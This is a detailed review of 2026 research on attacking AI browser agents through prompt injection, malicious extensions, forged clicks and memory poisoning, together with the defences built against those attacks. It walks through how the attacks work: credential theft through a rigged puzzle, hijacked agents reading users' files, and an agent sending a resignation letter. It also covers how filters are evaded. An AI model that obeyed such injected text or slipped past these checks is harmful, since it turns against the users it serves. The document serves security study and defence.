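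### BioShocking

In June 2026 LayerX, the firm behind the CometJacking link attack, published a test of six tools: Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome, and three browsers from smaller companies (Fellou, Genspark and Sigma). All six copied login credentials and gave them to the attacker. LayerX called the technique BioShocking, after a video game whose main character has been conditioned to obey a phrase.

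The user opens a page with a puzzle on it and asks the agent to win. The puzzle accepts five, not four, as the sum of two and two. Once the agent has worked out that wrong answers score, the game sends it to the address "/code" for the next move, which is to copy whatever text it finds in a box there. The address redirects to the user's work GitHub account, which is already logged in. The agent copies credentials for SSH, a system for logging in to other computers remotely, and submits them as its next move. None of the agents identified this as a breach of its safety rules, and LayerX describes one celebrating the result.

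LayerX argues that the agents had come to treat everything as fiction, so real-world rules no longer seemed to apply. The trick resembles a jailbreak in which the user tells a chatbot that a phishing email is for a training course, except that here a stranger supplies the story and the user is the victim. The explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it, because LayerX reports no success rates and no comparison run in which an ordinary page sent the agent to the same address. The redirect may account for much of the attack's success, as it did in the Trail of Bits exploits against Comet, which involved no game. The credentials were also a harmless text file that LayerX had planted.

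*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the vendors' responses as LayerX described them. OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas. Anthropic attempted a fix for its extension, but LayerX said the patch failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never answered. LayerX had sent its reports between October 2025 and January 2026, so the results describe the products as they were at least five months before the public heard about the problem. By LayerX's account, five of the six vendors had still not produced a working fix by then.

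### BragJack and trust inside the browser

An attacker can also command an agent without putting anything on a page for it to read. On September 16, 2026, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* described BragJack, a demonstration by Gal Weizman of Forever Security. Weizman used a malicious browser extension, an add-on program like an ad blocker, to attack the assistants in five products.

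All five products split the assistant into two parts. One part sits in the browser, where it can see the screen, open files or click, depending on the product. The other is the model, which runs on the vendor's servers and sends commands to the browser part. The browser part accepts commands from only one trusted web page, such as perplexity.ai for Comet. Extensions are not supposed to be able to send these commands, but many have permission to alter web pages, which can include the trusted one. Weizman's extension used that permission, along with another to change the browser's network traffic, to insert its own code into the trusted page. From there it could send commands to the assistant as if it were the vendor.

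| Product | Steer the agent | Read the user's files | Use camera and microphone | Bounty paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (Gemini Live) | No | Yes | Yes | $7,000 |
| Comet | Yes | Yes | No | $7,000 |
| Edge | Yes | No | No | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Yes | No | No | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | No | $600 |

In Chrome, the extension took over the assistant's access to the computer but did not steer an agent. The researchers said Comet fared worst because Perplexity had given its agent such broad powers. A hijacked Comet could read any file on the machine and list the sites the user had visited.

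Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, distinguishes this "Prompt Forcing" from classic prompt injection. An injection works only if the model treats text on a page as an instruction, whereas BragJack sends the attacker's text through the channel reserved for real instructions. Even a model that never followed instructions from a web page would follow the extension's, because nothing in its input would mark them as false. Better training can't help much with this, but ordinary software engineering can, by keeping extensions away from the trusted page. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, before Weizman extended the idea to the other products, and Microsoft fixed Edge in July.

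The attack is hard to start because the victim must already have installed the extension. An extension that can alter web pages may also be able to read the user's mail without help from any agent. The attacker gains most where the assistant can reach beyond web pages, as it could in Chrome and Comet. The official severity scores, 8.8 out of 10 for Chrome and 4.2 for Edge, are consistent with this. The other three findings have no public vulnerability number and are based on Forever Security's own account, though all three vendors paid for them. The Hacker News reported no use of BragJack by criminals.

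Lee, Keum and colleagues found a similar failure that needs no malicious extension. *Site Isolation is Dead* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) examined two open-source AI browsers and seven agent extensions, one of them with six million users. These products handle the user's requests in a separate process from those that display web pages, and the processes exchange messages. A hostile page that takes control of its own display process can forge a message containing a prompt, which the agent treats as the user's.

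All nine products were vulnerable. In one demonstration, the attacker used the agent to fetch a victim's unpublished paper from a conference website and send phishing emails in the victim's name. In a second, the attacker read stored conversations and account keys. Both attacks require a serious bug in the browser itself, which most people who post hostile comments won't have. But Lee and colleagues counted an average of at least one bug every two months in Chrome that let a page take over its display process. Normally the damage would stay largely within that process, but the agent lets the attacker reach every other site.

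### Four attacks in July, and five browsers in August

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, grouped four pieces of research that appeared within about ten days in July 2026 and argued that they exposed the same flaw, but the details of the research suggest at least two separate flaws.

Manifold Security's attack on Claude in Chrome resembled BragJack. Anthropic's extension offered nine built-in tasks and waited for the user to click before running one. It didn't check that a person had made the click, so another extension could forge one with six lines of code and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, rising to critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, because the reading then happened silently. The attacker could start only the tasks Anthropic had written and couldn't control the agent freely. The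 flaw was an ordinary programming error and didn't depend on misleading the model.

Adversa AI, a security company, lists the other three as an attack on ChatGPT's connectors (its direct links to services such as email), one on agents' memory, and one through browser extensions. The memory attack was probably GhostWriter. *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory* (Pal, 2026), published that same week, describes GhostWriter as planting false memories that influence an agent's later answers and actions. The hidden text can come in an email, an image's metadata or a document, and can affect a purchase or a meeting weeks later. *GhostWriter no es ciencia ficción* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), a Spanish blog post, credits the work to New Mexico State University and gives success rates of about 98% for getting the text into memory and about 60% for making it take effect later. The difference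 between these rates matters to an attacker, who can't choose when the user will next raise the subject.

GhostWriter depends on a model treating stored text as reliable, and the forged click on a program treating a fake event as real. In both cases, the agent has access to private accounts but no dependable way to check who is giving it orders.

Ordinary injection also still worked across vendors. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Zenity Labs made the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Atlas and Claude's extension act against their users. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* explains that the hostile text came in an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post, and the victim clicked nothing. Callahan reports that some vendors declined to patch the problem. OpenAI shut Atlas down four days after the presentation, under a plan it had already announced.

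CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* reported that any other extension could take over Claude's. In November, The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) then described another demonstration, in which an extension abused an Anthropic feature called Dispatch to approve prompts and run code outside the browser, on the user's computer, through the Claude desktop app.

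Companies that sell protection produced several of these tests. LayerX's *New BioShocking attack manipulates AI browser into data theft* (2026) appeared on a site advertising the firm's browser security platform, next to news that Akamai, a larger internet company, was buying LayerX. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported the Chrome flaw to Google and helped fix it. Its account of the flaw recommends the company's Prisma Browser as a defence. Zenity sells security for agents.

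The demonstrations have outside support. Google and Microsoft confirmed and repaired the flaws in their browsers, and two university teams with no defences to sell found closely related weaknesses. Commercial interest probably affects which results get published more than whether they are true. A firm that sells defences has little reason to announce that a browser resisted its attack, and "six out of six" makes a better headline than a success rate over hundreds of attempts. The security firms' tests are good evidence that an attack can work on a given product, but not of how often it would. Benchmarks that compare vendors' models are better suited to measuring that, though they have problems of their own.

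### Four shared causes

All the agents receive instructions and data through the same input. The BioShocking game, Zenity's emails and the injection attacks on Atlas all depend on this. So does poisoned memory, which re-enters that input later. Vendors differ in how well they have trained their models to resist, which is why the Washington team's crude instruction worked on Atlas and failed on three others. The shared input doesn't explain BragJack or the forged click.

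An attacker who misleads the model can steal from the user because the agent works in the user's logged-in session. Every agent in the Washington study could see pages with the user's own content, although Atlas in Agent Mode could do so only after the user had switched it to a logged-in state. BioShocking also reached GitHub through a logged-in session. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes the problem to how quickly companies added agents to existing browsers, giving them the browser's access to accounts without a matching form of isolation. Its main recommendation to developers is to extend the same-origin policy to the agent. The firm didn't name the products it tested because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure.

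Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon also all use Chromium, the open-source browser code that Google maintains, and Claude in Chrome runs on top of it. They therefore have much the same extension system, and an extension with two common permissions could attack all five. Agents in Chromium-based browsers can still differ in other respects. Brave's, for example, could neither read frames nor type.

Products differ most in the permissions they give their agents, and those permissions determine how much harm an attack can do. Comet's agent could open any file on the computer, and Claude's extension could run code on any site. Firefox gave its agent only the text of one page after a click. The same hostile sentence could reach all three agents, but Firefox's had no tools it could use to steal data.

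## The view that the flaw cannot be removed from language models

Language models receive instructions and untrusted content in the same input. This flaw is harder to fix than forged clicks or extensions' access to trusted pages, which vendors can block. Some of those who have written about it longest doubt that anyone can fix it while language models work as they do now. They include Simon Willison, who popularized the term "prompt injection"; the security writer Bruce Schneier; and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security. OpenAI, which sells agents, partly agrees.

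Sources that hold this view differ in how strongly they state it. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that it is "very possible" that developers will never fully stop prompt injection. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, calls it "an unsolvable problem". But a paragraph later they take the more defensible position that they don't know whether a model could be immune when commands and untrusted text pass through the same channel.

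On December 22, 2025, OpenAI announced a security update for its Atlas browser after its own automated testing had found a new class of attacks. In one, a user with a hostile email in their inbox asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, and it sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. The announcement, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". This admission carries weight because a vendor has more interest in calling its product safe than in lowering expectations.

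### One sequence, no privileges

A model's only input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and from it the model calculates how likely each possible next token is. David C summarizes this by saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. The word "send" gets the same vector whether it appears in the user's request or on a stranger's web page. In the next step, called attention, each position in the sequence draws information from earlier positions. How much position *i* draws from position *j* depends on a score, *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*, where *q* and *k* are vectors calculated from the contents of the two positions and *d* is the number of entries in each. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) points out that this formula has no term for where a token came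 from. Models do encode each token's place in the sequence, but that doesn't identify who wrote it.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces the role tags in vendors' message formats, such as "user" or "tool", to a formatting habit. An early model given the question "What is 1+1?" might continue with "What is 2+2?", so people wrote "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it to show that an answer came next. Vendors later replaced those words with tags that their software inserts, but a model still has to learn from examples what the tags mean.

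To test how well models learn this, Ye and colleagues built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role it has assigned to a token. They trained the probes on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. They then relabelled the users' words in 200 real conversations as tool output, the label a web page would carry. In all four models tested, the probes still rated the words as a user's, with an average probability between 76% and 88%, because the user-like style influenced the models more than the tag did.

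The confusion also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the researchers kept the hostile command the same and varied the text around it. They grouped the attempts by how strongly the command registered on the probes as a user's words. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% of the time in the highest. The researchers probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger ones may separate the roles better. Still, the result suggests that these models resist attacks largely by recognising familiar ones, which protects them less well against new ones.

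Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned the argument into a theorem. Suppose someone sees only a model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether its source was trusted or untrusted, with both equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

*P* = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical patterns and 1 if the patterns never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even a perfect guesser is wrong 5% of the time. Anyone can also rewrite a text in endless ways, by translating, misspelling or encoding it, while training covers a finite number of versions. Good behaviour on those versions can't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

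The theorem rules out a guarantee of security, but it doesn't show that a working attack exists. In Pant and colleagues' own small test, two open models refused all five injections. Their formal definition of security also requires only that a model make the same decision about a text however someone encodes it, so a model that obeyed every hidden command would meet the definition. The theorem's point about the limits of training still holds, but Willison had already made it without the mathematics in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, asking how confident a developer can be that telling a model to ignore hostile instructions "will work every time" when there are infinitely many ways to phrase them.

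### Why the repair for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Security engineers have seen data turn into commands before, and they know how to stop it in databases. Suppose a library's website looks up books with the database command

`SELECT shelf FROM books WHERE title = '...'`

and pastes whatever the visitor types between the quotation marks. A visitor who types a quotation mark ends the title early, and the database treats what follows as part of the command. That is SQL injection.

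The fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the title, and the database works out the command's structure from that. The title is sent separately, and the database can only compare it with other titles. If a visitor types an order to delete every record, the database searches for a book with that title and finds none. This protection works for every possible string, including new kinds of attack.

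David C's example for language models is a recruiter's program that asks a model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview. The developer might copy the database fix by putting the CV in a marked slot and telling the model that everything in the slot is data. But the model reads the markers as more tokens in the same sequence, so they only make it less likely to obey the hidden line, while a database placeholder makes it impossible for the database to run commands hidden in the data.

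A second difference is that the model has to interpret the CV to score it, whereas the database never has to interpret a title. "Ten years as a ward nurse" is supposed to change the score. "This candidate has already passed the first screening" might also be supposed to, but it could be a fact, a lie or a disguised instruction. If a developer cut the model off from the CV completely, it would have nothing to score.

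David C therefore prefers another comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". He advises developers to limit the damage the model can do and to distrust any product that promises to stop prompt injection.

### Agents that are supposed to obey what they read

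Even if untrusted text were perfectly labeled, an agent would still have to decide which instructions in that text to follow. For example, someone with a new router may tell an agent to follow the setup steps on the manufacturer's page, which neither the user nor the developer wrote. The page might list three numbered steps: rename the network, turn off the firewall, and send the password to a support address. The first is clearly within the request and the second might be. The third is not, but the user did not rule it out.

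The user has given the page some authority over the agent without saying how much. An agent that refused every instruction it read could not do this job, fill in a form according to its notes, or act on a colleague's email asking for the revised file. Shapira and colleagues exploited this by presenting the planted comments on their travel site as help with the user's task.

Schneier and Raghavan say language models lack a sense of context. A drive-through worker will take a customer's burger order but won't hand over the cash in the drawer. In a medical emergency, the worker will follow the same customer's directions if the customer is a doctor. A person's authority depends on the situation, which a "tool output" tag doesn't describe.

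OpenAI warns users against requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for hostile content to steer the agent. A narrow request leaves less room for that content to influence the agent, but the user has to know in advance what needs doing.

### Training models to rank instructions

The main attempt to make models treat text differently according to its role tag is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) gives their order of priority as the developer's system instructions, then the user's instructions, then tool output. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), training teaches a model to follow lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones, and to ignore those that conflict with them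 or ask for an unrelated task.

*IH-Challenge* (2026), a training set by Guo and colleagues, ranks instructions by source, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user and tool. Each rank's instructions define a set of acceptable responses, and the model should work down from the top, keeping track of which responses are still allowed. If the developer requires English, the user wants fewer than 50 words and a web page asks for French, the model should answer in English in fewer than 50 words. A program checks each answer, so training can continue automatically while an adversary writes new low-ranked messages. Training on this set improved GPT-5 mini's performance on a range of attack tests.

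A browsing agent may face more than four ranks of instructions, such as those from the vendor, the user's employer, the user, a colleague's email, a shop's page and an advertisement on that page. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested coding tasks with 6, 8 and 12 ranks, and every model's accuracy fell as the number of ranks grew. The number of conflicts between instructions also rose, from none to as many as 11, so the added ranks may not be the only cause.

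Schneier and Raghavan dismissed the instruction hierarchy in an essay that Willison (2025) quoted: "Instruction hierarchy? Attackers claim priority." Ye and colleagues found that such claims can work. Injections that announced themselves as the user's words made up about a quarter of their templates, but all of the top 5% when the probes ranked the templates by how much they resembled a user. Training may teach a model to discount such announcements, but it can't easily teach a model to ignore a hostile step that looks compatible with the task, because under the hierarchy the model is supposed to follow compatible steps.

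### Marking tokens by origin

Other researchers have changed the model so that the software gives each token a label, which a web page's author can't forge. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the vector of every token that counts as data by 90 degrees. From the first step of the calculation onwards, "send" on a web page then has a different vector from "send" in the user's request.

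The researchers tested the rotation on six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, trained on ordinary examples that contained no attacks. Compared with standard models given the same training, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of hidden instructions, and from 45% to 36% on a set of less familiar attacks. Results on the second set varied widely between models. The rate fell from 45.3% to 7.6% for Qwen3 8B but rose slightly for Llama 2 7B. When the researchers gave injected text the unrotated vectors that mark instructions, the model obeyed it almost twice as often, which shows that the rotation causes some of the resistance.

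Pant and colleagues count ASIDE as an early example of the separation that is necessary according to their theorem. But a 36% success rate is far from a guarantee. Although the page's author can't forge the mark, the model has to learn how to respond to it, and it learns this imperfectly. ASIDE also covers only a single request and reply, where the developer has decided beforehand what counts as data. An agent works through many rounds, and some of what it reads contains steps it should follow.

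Zhang and colleagues go further by restricting attention. They sort tokens into four groups: the operator's instructions, the model's output, the user's words along with other trusted material, and untrusted content. When the model's output or the user's words draw on untrusted tokens, the model subtracts a penalty, δ, from the attention score. Attention weights are exponential in the score, so this multiplies the untrusted token's raw weight by *e*^−δ. A penalty of 5 would cut the weight to less than 1% of its original value. The weight would never reach zero, although the researchers call the result a guarantee.

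In tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues report attack success rates near zero on four collections of attacks, against 17% to 33% for an undefended Llama model, with little change in the quality of ordinary answers. But the labels made the task much easier. In the training examples, and in the test examples built the same way, only the injected sentence was labelled untrusted, and the rest of the document counted as trusted. A browser cannot know which sentence on a page is hostile. Zhang and colleagues suggest labelling all outside content untrusted, but the penalty would then suppress the page the user wants the agent to read.

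*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) requires a finished solution to let the model use untrusted content for information without letting that content change its goals or permissions. Neither design meets this standard yet, but both weaken the claim that the flaw is permanent, because they show that the lack of any mark on a token is a choice designers can reverse. Pant and colleagues' theorem also leaves open the possibility of a solution, since it exempts models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, models whose attention is strictly blocked in places, and systems in which something outside the model decides which actions to allow.

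### Living without a guarantee

People fall for tricks too, and employers still give them passwords and bank cards. OpenAI says its goal is an agent that users can trust as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", which is a high standard but doesn't require perfection. Schneier and Raghavan describe a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded fast-food restaurant managers to strip-search their employees. They still think people have better defences than models do, including instinct, workplace procedures and the habit of stopping when something seems wrong.

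In a 2026 Anthropic study reported by Willison, however, people did worse than an automatic check. The study had 1,053 paid testers approve or refuse an agent's actions. Each saw one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it, while Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89%. The study shows that adding a human check to an unreliable model may not help much. It doesn't show that people are more gullible than models in general, because human judgement is at its worst when clicking through a long series of approvals.

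The better objection to the comparison with people is that an attack on a model can be reused. A con artist has to win over each victim separately, and the victims differ. Someone attacking an agent can buy the same product, experiment in private until an attack works, and then send it to everyone else who uses that model. If it works one time in a thousand, a million emails will hijack about a thousand agents. A commenter on Schneier's blog added that a model's weights stay fixed between updates, so an attack that works today will keep working until the vendor changes them.

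Vendors can also copy a defense to every user at once, as OpenAI did when it sent its retrained model to all Atlas users. An employer cannot do that with a lesson about fraud. Copied attacks also do not always work, as Chen and colleagues found when they replayed attacks word for word. An attacker who can rewrite an attack and try again has a much better chance than one who can only copy, so the danger depends heavily on how quickly the vendor notices the attempts.

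Few people who hold this view conclude that agents are useless. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) treats an injection as the first step in a longer attack, which gives defenders later chances to interrupt it. Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, an old flaw in which data written into a computer's memory runs as code. Engineers took about three decades to contain that flaw with a series of partial defences, and people used computers throughout. David C is more pessimistic about the meantime. Websites spread before their builders had learned to prevent SQL injection, and a decade of break-ins followed. He expects something similar if companies put language models into everything without planning for the flaw, and says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be the wrong place for a language model.

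Attack success rates fell sharply in mid-2026. In June, after 6,000 emailed attempts had failed to extract a secret from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, Willison (2026) wrote that the laboratories' training appeared effective. He still advised against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, since the failed attempts gave "no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker. Claude Opus 5 followed in July, and no attack succeeded against it in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that prevention remained impossible "in the general case" but that developers were "getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". One reader replied that the paper Schneier linked to was about jailbreaks and didn't prove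 that prevention was impossible, and that other architectures might not have the problem.

In August Anthropic announced that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against its coding agent's automatic mode. Willison said he would love to believe that the company had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation. Even if the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, a true success rate of about 0.4% could still produce 720 failures in a row. Later that month he publicised an attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger that reportedly beat the automatic mode 80% of the time. A reader pointed out that the model had never followed a hostile instruction in that attack, but had run a program without detecting that this would also run a file from a downloaded archive. Willison agreed and corrected his post.

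## The view that training and filters can make attacks rare enough

Companies that build agents argue that they don't have to prevent every prompt injection, because an agent could be worth using if attacks rarely worked. OpenAI says it aims to make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly". The main evidence for this view is that attack success rates have fallen a long way since 2025. Developers credit the fall to training models on attacks, using other models to search for new attacks, and placing filters around the agent.

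### Training on simulated attacks

Anthropic trains its models to resist injections through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and software adjusts its parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The company plants injections in simulated web content and rewards the model for recognising them as hostile and not complying. For example, a model might have to find the price of a tent on a mock shop page where one review contains an order to send the customer's address to a stranger. Some of the injections sound official or urgent, so the model also practises resisting pressure.

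OpenAI trains its models by rewarding them for resisting an attack while still finishing the user's task, because a model rewarded only for resistance could get a perfect score by refusing to do anything. It reports that this training made recent models more resistant without reducing their general abilities or making them refuse more legitimate requests.

A model may still learn to resist only the kinds of attack it has practised on. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for GPT-5.2, gives near-perfect results on two sets of injections, one in simulated email and the other in function calls. But OpenAI had taken both sets from the data it used for training, and it acknowledged that the results didn't represent the model's ability to handle new attacks. Eleven days after publishing the results, OpenAI announced that it had found the new class of attacks on Atlas.

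### Using a model to find the attacks

Human red teams, which test a system by attacking it, find inventive attacks, but they work slowly and produce too few examples to train on. Automating the work was difficult for indirect injection because an automated attacker needs a grader, a program that decides whether each attack worked. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that no single grader covers everything an attacker might want, and describes a method, developed by OpenAI, that generates rewards automatically.

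For Atlas, OpenAI trained a language model as the attacker and gave it a way to rehearse:

1. The attacker drafts an injection, such as a hostile email.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent against the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses that record to revise the draft, and repeats the simulation several times before settling on a final version.
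4. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker when the attack works, so it gets better at finding attacks.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the attacker, giving priority to attacks that the current version fails to resist, and sends the new version to users.
6. The attacker starts looking for weaknesses in the new version.

This process produced the email that made an agent resign on its user's behalf. According to OpenAI, the attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports. The records also showed where monitoring and the agent's standing instructions needed fixing. If criminals use a new technique against users, OpenAI can imitate it and put it through the same loop.

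OpenAI can read the agent's reasoning, which it doesn't show to users, and has far more computing power than most attackers. It is relying on these advantages to find most attacks before criminals do, but a criminal needs only one attack that OpenAI missed.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a larger version of the project, in which OpenAI trained an attacker and a varied group of defending models at the same time. Each exercise specified what the attacker controlled, such as a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and what counted as a successful attack. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find stronger and more varied attacks to keep earning rewards. OpenAI then used the finished attacker, GPT-Red, to write injections for training GPT-5.6. The company keeps GPT-Red out of its products so criminals can't use it.

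OpenAI tested GPT-Red, the automated attacker, on scenarios it hadn't trained on, using a copy of a public red-teaming contest with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human red-teamers found one in 13%. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had written that human researchers "consistently outperform" automated systems at finding creative attacks. Automated attackers may have overtaken people since then, but OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each side made.

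GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel a customer's order.

Training against known attacks greatly reduces their success but doesn't eliminate it. An early version of GPT-Red found what OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that they succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

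### Filters on both sides of the model

Because a trained model can still fail, developers also put filters around it. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare tents and the agent opens a page of reviews. An input filter inspects the page before the model acts on it. Anthropic's filters look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons, and if they find an attack, software changes how the model proceeds. If the filter misses the attack and the model obeys it, the model might then request to email the user's contacts to a stranger. An output filter inspects that request and can block it before software carries it out.

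Anthropic combines the two in auto mode, the setting that lets Claude act without asking for approval each time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently to succeed. Independence matters a great deal because the share of attacks that get past both filters is

*P*(both miss) = *P*(input filter misses) × *P*(output filter misses, given that the input filter missed)

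Suppose an input filter and an output filter each miss 10% of attacks when used alone. If their misses are independent, the output filter also misses 10% of the attacks that get past the input filter, so one attack in 100 gets through both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, ten in 100 get through, and the output filter adds no protection.

Anthropic has some reason to expect its filters to fail independently, because they inspect different things. Rewording an instruction to get it past the input filter doesn't make the resulting theft harder for the output filter to detect. But if an attack only slants the agent's answer, the output filter has nothing to block. In Wang and colleagues' study, a seller got an assistant to promote a product. That seller would have had to get past only the input filter and the model's own resistance.

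### BrowseSafe and the cost of false alarms

After the attacks on Comet, Perplexity developed a filter called BrowseSafe, which came with a test collection of 14,719 pages. BrowseSafe++, released in October 2026, expanded the collection to 38,675 pairs of pages. Chen and colleagues used it to train two new detectors called BrowseSafe-Guard, one for page text and one for screenshots. Each has only 0.8 billion parameters. Running the text detector costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with roughly $19 to $181 for leading general-purpose models.

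Ordinary pages are full of instructions, such as "Add to basket" and "Enter your postcode", so a detector can't simply flag every command. Each pair in BrowseSafe++ therefore consists of an attacked page, *x*⁺, and a control page, *x*⁻, which is the same except that it lacks the injection. Training minimises the loss

*L* = ½[BCE(*f*(*x*⁺), 1) + BCE(*f*(*x*⁻), 0)] + λ · Softplus(*m* − *f*(*x*⁺) + *f*(*x*⁻))

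where *f* is the detector's score for a page. The part in square brackets uses binary cross-entropy (BCE), a standard penalty for giving a page the wrong label. The last part adds a penalty that shrinks as the attacked page outscores its twin by more than a margin, *m*, and λ sets how heavily that penalty counts. Since the twins share a topic and layout, the detector can't tell them apart by those features and has to respond to the injection itself.

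The test used 18,350 pages, half of which contained an attack. The table shows results on the pages' HTML code. The catch rates are calculated from the accuracy and false-alarm rates that Chen and colleagues published.

| Detector | Attacked pages caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 22.7% |
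| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |

Haiku 4.5 caught about as many attacks as BrowseSafe-Guard, but it also flagged two-thirds of the clean pages. An agent that stopped at every flag would be nearly useless with Haiku as its filter. Opus 5.5 flagged fewer clean pages but missed about a fifth of the attacks.

When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 pages and 100 of them contain an injection. BrowseSafe-Guard would catch about 98 of the attacks and wrongly flag about 1,350 clean pages, so more than 90% of its warnings would be false. A product might respond to a flag by removing the passage or asking the user. But removing text can break the task, as the filters did in Liu and colleagues' tests of WebTrap, and users who see mostly false warnings will probably start to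 ignore them.

BrowseSafe-Guard also had an advantage over the general-purpose models because it was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection, while they received only a prompt. The collection's screening also left out any attack it failed to detect, so the catch rates are probably too high for the web as a whole. Results also depended on the page format. The detector's false-alarm rate rose to 7.4% when it received pages as Markdown, a simplified text version. The screenshot detector caught about 93% of attacked pages and wrongly flagged 6.1% of clean ones.

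Chen and colleagues' results support using separate filters. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged that page as an attack when asked only to classify it. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, and GPT-5.5 on 1.97%. A second copy of the same model, asked only to inspect the page, could therefore have prevented many of these failures.

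However, combining detectors helps less than it would if they missed attacks independently. The open model GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.70% of attacks in its best text format. When Chen and colleagues counted an attack as caught if the model flagged it in any of three formats, the figure rose to 87.68%. About 12% of attacks still escaped, compared with the roughly 3% that would have escaped if the model's misses in the three formats had been independent. The combination would also have flagged at least 35% of clean pages, because the model wrongly flagged that many in one format alone.

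Different models tend to fail on the same tasks too. Chen and colleagues developed attacks separately against seven agents, trying 1,024 tasks on each, and attacks eventually succeeded against all seven on 27.73% of the tasks. If the failures were independent, that figure would be only about 12%, the product of the seven individual success rates. Some tasks are evidently easier to attack whichever model is used. These were failures of agents rather than filters, but they are a reason to measure how often two layers of defense miss the same attacks before multiplying their failure rates.

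### Anthropic's browser results

Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser agents since August 2025, but it has changed the test during that time. When it announced the pilot of its Chrome extension, it reported results from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them.

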